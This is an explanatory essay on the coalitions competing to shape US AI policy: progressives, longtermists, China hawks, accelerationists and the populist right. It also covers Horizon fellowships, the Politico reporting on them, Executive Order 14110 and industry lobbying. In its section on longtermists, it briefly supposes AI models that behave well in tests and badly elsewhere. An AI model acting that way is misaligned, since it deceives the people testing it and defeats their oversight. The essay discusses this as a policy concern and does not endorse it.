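# Progressives, longtermists and AI hawks: how rival coalitions compete to shape US artificial intelligence policy

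## The three coalitions and what each wants from government

Artificial intelligence policy in the United States consists of the laws, presidential orders, agency rules and spending decisions that the federal government uses to promote, test, buy and restrict AI. Mostly specialists followed the subject until November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Since then, three coalitions have pressed the government to act. Progressives want to curb corporate power and the harms that AI does now. Longtermists want to prevent a catastrophe from more advanced AI. AI hawks want the United States to stay ahead of China. All three deal constantly with the accelerationists, who are investors, companies and officials that want AI built fast under few rules, and with the populist right, conservatives who distrust those companies.

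The division into three coalitions comes from *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier and Sanders, 2023), which calls them reformers, doomsayers and warriors. (Nathan Sanders is a data scientist, not Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont.) Schneier and Sanders suggested that readers could tell the groups apart by vocabulary, since reformers speak of ethics or integrity, doomsayers of safety, and warriors of security. The essay openly advocates for the reformers, and few doomsayers or warriors would have chosen those names for themselves. But Schneier and Sanders rightly observed that people who all said they were worried about AI were worried about quite different things.

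Political scientists use the word "coalition" more strictly than journalists do. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework to explain how policy changes over long periods. According to the textbook chapter *Advocacy Coalitions*, they define a coalition as people in different positions (legislators, agency officials, lobbyists, researchers) who share basic values and a view of what causes a problem, and coordinate their activity over time. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) advise researchers to study periods of ten years or more. The framework also ranks beliefs by depth. People almost never give up their basic values, they revise their view of a whole policy field slowly, and they trade away a preference for one legal instrument fairly readily. Two coalitions can therefore back the same bill while sharing few basic values or views about the policy field.

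### Progressives

The progressive coalition grew out of research that began in the mid-2010s, when academics and some company scientists started measuring how automated systems treated different groups of people. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for journalists new to covering AI, traces much of the field's energy to 2016 findings of racial bias in facial recognition and sentencing software. These researchers organized around the AI Now Institute, Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and an annual conference on fairness and accountability. In 2020 Google fired Timnit Gebru, a co-leader of its AI ethics team, who had warned about the risks of ever-larger language models. Two years later the White House science office drew on the field's work for its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

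Over time the researchers merged into a broader left-wing opposition to how companies now build AI, with complaints about energy, water, copyright and jobs. Its best-known politicians are Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. In the September 2026 edition of *The AI Factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, Gage treats the newer wing as a separate faction, the AI Populists. She says it starts by asking who has power, while other factions start by asking what AI is. Its organisers regard surveillance, deepfakes and lost jobs as real grievances and as a way to win support for demands about wealth and control.

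*The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025) describes a camp of "skeptics" that overlaps heavily with the progressives. These skeptics want the Federal Trade Commission to police AI as a consumer product, employers to audit hiring software for bias, and antitrust enforcers to act against consolidation in the industry. Schneier and Sanders also propose a "public option", an AI system that a public body would develop to counterbalance private ones. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Casar go much further. According to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026), they would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

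Most of the progressive case does not depend on predictions about future AI. A hiring tool that marks down women's résumés does harm whether or not AI ever surpasses human intelligence, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google already control roughly two thirds of the world's cloud computing. The case also needs no new legal ideas. Tran points out that Congress once forced railways to divest from coal and telephone companies to connect their networks, and that it could similarly separate chips from cloud computing, and cloud computing from AI models. The argument is weaker against dangers that come without warning, because liability and consumer law mostly act after somebody has been hurt. That would be too late if society could not recover from the first serious accident.

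Progressives also disagree about what to stop. Construction unions want the jobs that data centres bring and resist talk of a moratorium. Gage finds that the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, has not united its members behind a single position on AI.

### Longtermists

Justen traces the longtermists to a mailing list called the Extropians, around 1995. Its members looked forward to machines that would surpass human intelligence, and a teenager on the list, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted them built as soon as possible. By 2001 he was trying to work out how to make such a machine benevolent, but he never found an answer that satisfied him. A community of anxious readers formed around his writing and the website LessWrong.

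It came to overlap with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good. Effective altruists began by giving to very poor people. Some of their leading thinkers then began to give great weight to the lives of people not yet born, a view philosophers call longtermism. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, so avoiding it became their top priority. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, now called Coefficient Giving, made advanced AI an official cause in 2016.

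ChatGPT drew people with no stake in these debates into the coalition. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The coalition's organisations now include the Center for AI Safety and its lobbying arm, the Future of Life Institute, Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Its closest allies in elected office have included state legislators Alex Bores of New York and Scott Wiener of California, who each wrote a state AI safety law.

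Kaste, in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, reduces the fear to the question of how companies that build something smarter than people would keep it on people's side, which researchers call the alignment problem. The argument for government action starts from the fact that companies are openly trying to build such systems, though nobody has shown how to guarantee what a system more capable than its makers will do. A failure might be impossible to reverse, so the usual method of regulating, which is to wait for accidents and learn from them, would not work. Any company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors, so only a government can slow them all. For someone who accepts these steps, even a modest chance of catastrophe is enough to justify inspections.

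Critics usually attack the third step. Schneier and Sanders cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects people to see the dangers coming and have time to change course. Much of the disagreement is over this prediction. Brooks is right, and ordinary regulation will be enough, if AI improves gradually and its failures show up in small ways first, but not if it improves quickly or if models behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

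The demands vary with the degree of alarm. Tran lists licences for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), compulsory audits before release and an international body to coordinate standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asks for less in *Our Priorities*. It wants protection for whistleblowers and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, with a basis in statute. ARI also opposes any federal law that would override state AI laws (preemption) unless strong federal rules come with it. MIRI's people go furthest and want development to stop. The two wings quarrel most bitterly over Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 because they thought OpenAI careless. People around Coefficient Giving tend to think it is good to have a cautious company at the front of the field,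 while people around Yudkowsky tend to consider Anthropic hypocritical.

### AI hawks

Hawks treat AI as a matter of national security, and they are found in government more than in movements. Hausenloy (2025), an independent policy researcher, traces them in part to the first Trump administration, which tied American leadership in AI to economic and national security in a 2019 executive order. Jake Sullivan and Ben Buchanan held this view in the Biden White House, as did Mike Waltz when he was national security adviser in the second Trump administration. Outside government, its advocates include think tanks such as the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, and Eric Schmidt, the well-connected former chief executive of Google.

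Hawks most fear that China will build superintelligence first, or will use American technology to arm itself and watch its own people. Some also fear that terrorists will gain access to weapons of mass destruction. Hawks' preferred policy is export controls, which are federal limits on selling listed goods to foreign buyers, in this case the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI. China has plenty of talented engineers but less computing power than the United States, and American companies design the best chips, so restricting chip sales targets China's weakest point. Hawks can also argue that American restraint at home does nothing to restrain Beijing, so anyone who wants time to make AI safe should want a long American lead, which would let the United States slow down to take precautions and still stay ahead.

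Schneier and Sanders argue that AI research is international and that no country will end up with a monopoly. They also question motives, noting that Schmidt warns legislators about China while investing in national security businesses. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes a related charge against the AI companies, which have linked rivalry with China to requests for lighter rules at home in their submissions to the government. Self-interest does not make a warning false, but a legislator who hears about the Chinese threat from a company with something to sell should check whether disinterested sources make the same claim.

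### Accelerationists and the populist right

Many of the alliances among these three coalitions formed against a common opponent, the accelerationists. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, appeared on Twitter in late 2022 as the half-serious view that intelligence should spread through the universe as fast as physics allows. Marc Andreessen, a founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it a more practical form. As Silicon Valley moved towards Donald Trump, these ideas reached the White House, where the investor David Sacks was adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until 2026. Meta and the chip designer Nvidia side with the accelerationists on most questions.

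Accelerationists argue that delay leaves diseases uncured and holds back economic growth. They point to nuclear power, which they say environmentalists nearly ended through regulation in the late twentieth century, using arguments that also appealed to survival. They add that expensive rules favor the largest companies, which can pay for lawyers, and hurt new ones. When the heads of several leading laboratories called for a slower pace in September 2026, Sacks replied, according to Basu, that if they thought the work was moving too fast, they could slow themselves down without using Washington to hold back their competitors. His reply does not address the reason an economist would give for a common rule, which is that a company that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors.

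The populist right and the accelerationists share Trump's voters but have little else in common. The populist right's public voices include the former White House strategist Steve Bannon, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, the former representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida. Hausenloy identifies two groups within it: religious traditionalists who object to the attempt to build "machine gods", and workers who remember what trade deals did to factory towns and expect automation to do the same. The Institute for Family Studies speaks for parents worried about chatbots and children, and its fellow Michael Toscano wants religious Americans to have a formal voice in the administration's AI policy. In Congress, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee has proposed a single federal rulebook to protect groups including children and creative workers.

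Mitchell (2026), in *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, quotes Tim Estes, who runs a company that makes the internet safer for children, as saying that the populist, pro-family and national security parts of Trump's coalition make up more than 80% of its base. Estes is a participant in the fight and cites no survey for the figure. The accelerationists still hold the stronger position inside the administration. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, explains why their opponents' numbers alone have not displaced them. A Republican turn against AI would break the party's alliance between technology money and its populist wing, and that alliance already takes careful handling.

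Most members of Congress belong to none of these coalitions, which spend much of their effort trying to persuade them. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes the great majority of elected Republicans as generally pro-business, not very well informed about AI and open to persuasion. In September 2026, Democrats agreed that AI was an urgent issue but had no common plan.

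### Where the groups stand on six issues

The table gives each group's most typical position in 2025 and 2026. "No common line" means members either disagree or have not taken up the issue.

| | Testing of models | State laws | Chip exports | Data centres | Military use | Public research money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Progressives** | Bias audits, federal safety reviews; some want a pause | Keep them | Some would sell only to countries with AI safety rules | Many want a moratorium; building unions do not | Against automated warfare and mass surveillance | A public alternative to private AI |
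| **Longtermists** | Compulsory before release | Keep them unless strong federal rules replace them | Strict limits, with checks on where chips are | No common line | Deter rivals from a dash to superintelligence | More for computing, science and chip plants |
| **AI hawks** | Split: security tests by government, or few rules | No common line | Strict limits | Build fast | Adopt AI and help to develop it | Large programmes, for some a "Manhattan Project" |
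| **Accelerationists** | Voluntary standards | Override them with one federal framework | Sell widely | Build fast | In favour, to beat China | Mainly private investment, with public help for infrastructure |
| **Populist right** | Audits and human oversight | Mostly keep them | No sales to China | Local control or limits | Wary of conflict with China | No common line |

The accelerationists' opponents differ by column. On chips, they face some part of every other group. On data centres, they face progressives and the populist right, while many hawks side with the accelerationists. The longtermists' entry on research money surprises people who think of them as enemies of technology. But CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, wants more federal money for American chip plants, according to its *Action Fund Policy Priorities*, and it joined a Senate initiative to make American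 science ten times faster by 2030.

### How well the labels hold

The hawks are the hardest group to justify calling a coalition, because their goal of beating China doesn't set them apart. Justen, whose employer takes money from Coefficient Giving, leaves them off his list of AI "tribes" because nearly everyone in Washington shares that goal and each group uses it to sell its own policy. Safety advocates argue that regulation will help beat China by building trust, so that more people adopt American AI. Accelerationists argue that the way to beat China is to leave companies alone. On chips, longtermists and traditional security hawks want to deny Chinese developers computing power, while accelerationists want to sell them American chips so that the world comes to depend on American technology.

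Hausenloy divides AI hawks into two groups. "Accelerate America" hawks want faster permits, fewer rules and closer work between AI laboratories and the military. "Obstruct China" hawks want export controls, secrecy about how companies train their models, and government security tests. He argues that officials fall into one group or the other depending on how dangerous they think advanced AI is in itself, since there is no point in winning a race to a machine that nobody can control. The most extreme "Obstruct China" hawks, in his account, would give up American superintelligence in return for an agreement, with inspections, that China will not build it either, which is much the same treaty that longtermists want.

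Some people already belong to both the longtermist and hawk camps. The CAIS Action Fund, the safety group that grew out of the extinction statement, says its purpose is to maintain American leadership in AI and guard against threats to national security. Its proposals to the government rest on *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety; Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI; and Eric Schmidt, whom Schneier and Sanders had cited two years earlier as an example of a warrior. The group may have come to believe in the contest with China or learned to speak to Republicans, and probably did some of both, though it is hard to tell from outside.

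Other maps of the field tend to leave the hawks out. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized, it's worse than that* (2023) also counted three extremes, a few months before Schneier and Sanders did, but its third was Andreessen. The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain divides the field into accelerationists, safetyists and skeptics. Gage's November 2026 edition lists six factions, none of them hawks. *AI discourse analyzed* used an AI model to summarise the views of about 740 prominent Twitter accounts and grouped the summaries into five clusters, none of which was about China. That result is weak evidence, because people who post constantly about AI are a poor sample of the people who write export rules, and a committee aide or a Commerce Department official may never post at all.

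The label "hawk" is clearly useful on one issue, chip exports. The American Conservative finds that these exports divide people on the right who otherwise agree about AI. Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, favour sales to Chinese customers, while analysts at the American Enterprise Institute and Hudson, who are friendly to AI in most respects, oppose them. People's views of China predict this split, while their enthusiasm for AI or fear of it would not. The word is therefore worth keeping for those who put the rivalry with China first even when it costs American companies money, though readers can infer very little from it about those people's views on state safety laws.

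"Longtermist" is also a flawed label, because many of the people it covers reject the idea. Alexander (2022), writing from inside the movement in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If that is roughly right, the people in danger are alive now, and nobody needs a theory about distant generations to want to save them. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* likewise argues that curbing such risks matters without any grand philosophy. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* describes how even committed longtermists have moved over the past decade towards other dangers, above all that a few people might use AI to seize extreme power, a worry progressives would recognise. The name still describes where the coalition's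 money and early members came from, but senators can want AI companies to test for catastrophic risks without having any opinion on the far future.

The line between progressives and longtermists has moved the most since 2023. Reformers complained then that talk of extinction drew attention away from real victims, and some still do. But the bill to ban superintelligence comes from Bernie Sanders and Casar, both on the left of the Democratic side. Inside AI Policy reports that Bernie Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, two of the best-known progressives in Congress, have also introduced a bill to ban exports of advanced chips to any country without rules against "existential" risks from AI. The bill uses export controls, which hawks favor, to address the risks that concern longtermists. Nathan Sanders and Schneier have also changed how they describe the coalitions. In *As the US Midterms Approach,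 AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), they prefer to divide the politics of AI between populists and defenders of institutions, and argue that Trump broke with his own populism when he moved against state AI laws.

The groups fit the political scientists' definition to different degrees. Longtermists and the research wing of the progressives each have shared beliefs, organisations and about ten years of coordinated work. Hawks agree on the problem and coordinate mainly over chips. Accelerationism has been a named movement only since late 2022, and the populist right took up AI in earnest even later. This is consistent with Ingold, Fischer and Varone (2025), who write that people in a new policy field have not yet settled what they believe, and that it remains largely unclear how they organise and whom they work with.

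The labels still help show what a group means when it asks for something. Gage notes that "safety" refers to extinction for one faction, discrimination for another and child protection for the populist right, while accelerationists take it to mean a plan by big companies to write their own rules. All of these groups can vote for a bill with "safety" in the title, but they will disagree when somebody has to decide which tests a company must run. The labels are a fair guide to which group will withdraw its support first.

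### How a demand becomes federal policy

An ordinary bill needs to pass the House and the Senate, where most legislation requires 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and then get the president's signature. Congress can override a veto only with two thirds of each chamber. Trump's known hostility to AI regulation therefore lowers every proposal's chances of becoming law from the start. In September 2026, Basu judged that agreement on federal rules was almost unimaginable that year.

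Legislators' favourite way round these obstacles is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets policy for the armed forces. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. Neither party wants to be responsible for its failure, so members try to attach provisions that could not pass alone. A few committee leaders do much of the bargaining in private. In November 2025, accelerationists tried and failed to insert language overriding state AI laws.

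The defence act authorises programmes but does not fund them. Funding comes from appropriations, the spending laws that Congress must renew each year, so an agency can have an impressive mission and little money to carry it out. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, for example, credits CAISI with the right expertise but finds it short of money, authority and influence. Safety groups that ask Congress to "codify" CAISI want it established by statute. A later administration could then not close it with a memo, but it would still need an appropriation every year.

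A president who cannot get a law passed, or does not want to wait for one, can sign an executive order, which tells federal agencies how to use powers and money they already have. It takes effect without a vote, and the next president can revoke it just as easily, as Trump did with Joe Biden's order on AI. An order cannot repeal a state law, so when Trump moved against state AI laws in December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue the states, threatened to withhold federal broadband money from them, and asked his advisers to draft the federal statute that Congress had twice declined to pass. Bannon called the order "entirely unenforceable".

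Agencies also make policy under older laws. The Commerce Department can tighten or loosen the limits on chip sales through rules and licences, without a vote in Congress. The administration restricted Nvidia's H20 chip this way in April 2025. On chip sales, a coalition may therefore get more by persuading a few officials than by spending years building a Senate majority.

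## Paid fellows and the 2023 contest for Washington's attention

The coalitions first fought openly in the autumn of 2023, over who paid the salaries of a few government aides. Congress had begun to consider rules for AI, but hardly anyone on its staff knew the subject well. A new charity, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, lent it fellows who did. Much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, the longtermist funder now called Coefficient Giving. Critics, many of them progressives, said the funder was using these fellows to shift Washington's attention from harms already happening to speculative disasters.

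### How a Horizon fellowship works

Open Philanthropy started the programme itself. Applications closed in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. In its call, Open Philanthropy asked for people interested in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology, and it kept a say in whether a fellow could stay for a second term. The programme was led by Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had helped launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said that the foundation incubated the project because he had no charity of his own, and that he ran it independently from the beginning. After one round of fellows, he set up Horizon as a separate organisation.

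The steps have changed little since then. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes them for the group starting in 2027. Horizon selects fellows through written questions, interviews, references and a short paid test. From January to March, the fellows train part-time and online in how the government works and how to write a policy memo, then spend a weekend in Washington. In April and May they approach offices they want to join. Horizon makes introductions and coaches them for interviews, but each office decides whom to take. Nearly all fellows find a place. Horizon pays them from the start of the placement, for six or twelve months at first and up to two years in total. The host office directs their work.

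In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year. Zwetsloot said then that he did not want salaries high enough to attract people who would never accept government pay. The 2027 rate is $130,000, with at least $190,000 for a new senior grade. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) describes a faster scheme that Horizon also runs for experienced specialists in AI security. Its senior fellows start at $250,000, well above the top of the general federal pay scale, so Horizon now pays some people more than their host agencies normally could.

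The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 does not seem to cover the placements in Congress, although press accounts usually give it as the legal basis for all of these placements. According to OPM's official description, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the act covers temporary assignments between the federal government and states, universities and other eligible organisations. The regulations in the eCFR, the government's online code of rules, let the head of a federal agency make such an assignment for up to two years. To qualify, a nonprofit must prove that one of its principal functions is advice, research or education for governments or universities. The act's definition of a federal agency includes the executive branch and a few legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress, but does not mention the offices of senators and representatives.

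Congress sets its own rules for fellows. The House Ethics Committee allows members to accept temporary help from fellows in mid-career education programmes. The programme's sponsor must be independent of any congressional office and willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing. Members may choose their fellows but may not raise money for a programme that places fellows with them. The Senate has its own version of these rules.

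Congressional offices accept fellows because the help is free and they have little of their own. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, found that as late as October 2026 no House member appeared to employ anyone to work only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first. In other offices, AI is one of several subjects an aide covers, so a fellow who works only on AI can easily become the person whose memos the member reads.

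### What Politico reported

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises an investigation of the fellowships that Politico published in October 2023. Politico found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was then leading the Senate's work on AI with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and each of those three colleagues had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from a job at OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Science Committee and the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

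Lazzaro overstated the case by calling this covert influence, since Open Philanthropy had published a list of its 2022 fellows and the office each had joined, including Heinrich's. But Heinrich's bills did not show who was paying his aide.

Horizon replied that it took no positions on policy, that fellows and their hosts set the agenda, and that it refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. Zwetsloot could point to fellows whose work had nothing to do with extinction, including one who helped to run the government's free Covid test programme and others who studied how to audit AI tools for equity. But the critics had a point about selection, because if the application form had favoured people who worried about the long term, nobody had to give the first fellows instructions.

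In a follow-up that December, Politico reported that staff at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the government, had supplied "substantial" written drafts for Joe Biden's executive order on AI, especially for section 4, which deals with safety and security. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had founded CSET and then served in Biden's White House until June 2022, but RAND later said that he had no part in writing the order.

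Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), noted in a letter to Matheny that a senior RAND official had given Congress six recommendations in September 2023 and that all six appeared in the order six weeks later. This is the best evidence of influence in the affair, but it isn't proof, because others were urging some of the same measures and leading AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models before release. Other parts of the letter are unreliable. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic, but its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The real connections are a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 and Moskovitz's personal investment in Anthropic in 2021. Cruz also named Matheny as a current trustee of Anthropic, a post Matheny had given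 up the previous December.

### Distraction and regulatory capture

Before anyone wrote about the paid fellows, progressives had already complained that focusing on future AI risks was a distraction. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that talk of hypothetical risks hid what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power.

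The argument depends on Congress's limited time and attention. A committee can hold only so many hearings, and a senator will fight hard for perhaps one AI bill. If the aide who plans those hearings came to Washington to prevent human extinction, rules on hiring software or facial recognition will have to wait. Companies benefit from the delay because a rule about future superintelligence, unlike one about hiring software, would cost them nothing this year.

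Critics of licensing say it would benefit the companies it is meant to restrain, a problem economists call regulatory capture. Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked a Senate panel in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models. The fixed cost of a licence would burden new companies most. The government also lacks people who know how to test such models, so it would have to ask the leading companies what the tests should be. Researchers who publish their models free of charge might have no way to comply. People on the right made the same argument. Cruz wrote that the order would "protect powerful and established AI companies", and accelerationists have made similar claims ever since.

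Longtermists answer the first charge by denying that the two kinds of harm compete. They argue that testing before release, accident reporting and whistleblower protections help against biased models as well as dangerous ones. On capture, they reply that licensing can be limited to companies above a very high threshold of computing power, covering a handful of rich companies and no start-ups. They add that big companies have mostly acted as though safety rules would cost them money, as the lobbying of 2024 suggests.

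The reply on regulatory capture is good, but it depends on the threshold staying high as computing gets cheaper and on somebody other than the licensed companies writing the tests. In 2023 nobody could promise either. Large companies also had different interests. Licensing would have hurt Meta, which gave its models away, more than OpenAI, which did not.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested part of the distraction charge. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern. This is evidence against the idea that the public worries less about one risk when it worries more about another. It is weaker evidence about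 Senate committees, because their time for hearings is limited.

### Access and influence

A fellow in an office is evidence of access. Showing influence would require knowing what the office would have done without the fellow, and offices that ask for an AI expert tend to be interested in AI already. Heinrich, for example, helped found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before his fellow arrived.

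The most suggestive cases involve China. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* cites a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee whose profile on Horizon's website credits her with "supporting export controls". Senator Jim Banks of Indiana had a Horizon fellow while his office and Elizabeth Warren's were writing joint letters about Nvidia, and he introduced a bill on chip exports in August 2025. His office would not say whether the fellow had worked on it. But Banks had long been a China hawk and needed no persuading. The same article counts nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices that have taken fellows, which is consistent with Horizon's claim to be nonpartisan. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still considers it a conflict of interest for fellows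 to work on policies in which their funder has a stake, whatever the fellows think.

His objection is harder to apply to Ben Buchanan, one of the architects of Biden's limits on chip sales. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny brought him into the White House from Georgetown's CSET under the 1970 act. CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, nearly all its funding. But the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary every month, so taxpayers paid him. Buchanan says he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them, but even then rich donors' preferences get more attention than other people's.

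Eric Schmidt had used a similar route earlier. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), written for the privacy group EPIC, describes how Schmidt's philanthropy indirectly paid the man who became chief of staff of the White House science office, along with other staff there. Six months later that office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which progressives had wanted and which shows none of Schmidt's preoccupation with China. This suggests that paying an office's staff does not determine what the office writes.

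Fellowships may influence policy more through fellows' later careers than through any one bill. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a review by the donor-advising charity Founders Pledge, found that every early fellow who finished had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon now puts the share at over 90%. Once former fellows are earning government salaries, nobody can tell how much of their work to credit to the original donor.

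On the public record, Open Philanthropy bought a great deal of access in 2023. RAND, which it funded, very probably influenced section 4 of the executive order, but there is no comparable evidence that a Horizon fellow changed a senator's mind.

### What the executive order gave each coalition

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The Blueprint of October 2022 had earlier set out five principles: people should have safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, privacy, notice when an automated system is in use, and a human to turn to when it fails. The Blueprint was nonbinding advice and did not discuss extinction or loss of control.

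The order was binding, though mostly on federal agencies. Section 4 reflected longtermists' priorities. Using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, Biden required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No model known at the time had used that many operations, so this threshold applied to future models. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Biden also told agencies to set standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA, in case somebody used AI to design a pathogen. Longtermists did not get a licensing requirement. A company had to report an alarming test result, but nothing in the order let the government stop it from releasing the model. A federal testing institute followed within days.

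Hawks got provisions in the same section. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them, and the Commerce Department was told to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models. Biden also asked for a national security memorandum on AI and easier visas for foreign AI specialists, whom hawks wanted working in America. The measure hawks cared about most, tighter limits on chip sales, had come out separately two weeks earlier.

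For progressives, the order went further than the Blueprint. It directed the Justice Department to coordinate civil rights enforcement against automated discrimination, and the Labor Department to write principles for employers and guidance on hiring by federal contractors. It encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to use its powers on competition. Its most practical part required the White House budget office to set minimum practices for any federal AI that affected people's rights or safety. The order took several of these from the Blueprint by name, including notice, checks for discrimination and human review of adverse decisions. An agency that could not follow these practices would have to stop using the system.

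The order therefore fits poorly with the distraction charge. RAND helped to draft it, but it also turned part of the progressives' charter into instructions for the whole executive branch. Private employers and landlords received only guidance, but in effect the AI laboratories did too, apart from their duty to report.

Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and the safety reports stopped. A weaker version of the progressives' gain survived, because the budget office's replacement memo of April 2025 kept tests, impact assessments and human oversight for federal AI that seriously affects people. In June 2026, Trump signed a much weaker order on frontier models. It asks developers to voluntarily give the government 30 days of early access and, according to the American Institute of Physics, states that it creates no licensing requirement.

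### The Insight Forums and the industry's recovery

While the White House wrote its order, Schumer held nine closed meetings, the AI Insight Forums, between September and December 2023. He hoped to educate senators quickly and produce bipartisan legislation. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Altman came to the first, along with union and civil rights leaders. Schumer asked whether the government should help regulate AI, and everyone in the room raised a hand. Warren objected that senators were hearing from billionaires behind closed doors. Josh Hawley, from the populist right, refused to attend.

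Longtermists did not appear to control the agenda, although all three of Schumer's partners had Horizon fellows. Later sessions covered jobs, high-risk uses such as policing and health, elections, privacy and copyright. Only one, in December, dealt with doomsday scenarios, and it was held on the same day as a session on national security. The forums led to a spending roadmap in May 2024 but no law on either present harms or catastrophe.

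Longtermists expanded beyond fellowships. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) found several new groups, most of them linked to effective altruism. Eric Gastfriend, who runs a telehealth company, was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation himself. The AI Policy Institute, funded by anonymous donors in technology and finance, had met two dozen lawmakers within about two months of its launch. The Center for AI Safety had just registered its first federal lobbyist.

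Industry had far more to spend. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government on all subjects in 2022, while Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent charity. By early 2024 IBM and Meta were leading a loose campaign on AI that also included Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was more a business opportunity than a danger, and that strict rules would hand America's lead to China.

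Some legislators grew more cautious about regulating advanced AI at about this time. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out, now told Politico that he would need to know what specific harm a law was meant to prevent. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who co-chaired the House task force on AI with Lieu, called licensing "the wrong path" after months of conversations with IBM and its allies. As with Horizon's fellows, it would be a mistake to assume that IBM's lobbyists were responsible, since Obernolte has a master's degree in AI and may well have reached that view without them. Lieu's question was also fair, and in 2024 longtermists could answer it mostly with forecasts.

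A later episode is better evidence of influence than any fellowship. In May 2026 the White House called off a ceremony just before Trump was due to sign an order on AI, reportedly stricter than the one he signed in June. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Zuckerberg and David Sacks played a key part in lobbying him not to sign. Both could speak to the president directly, so they didn't need anyone on his staff.

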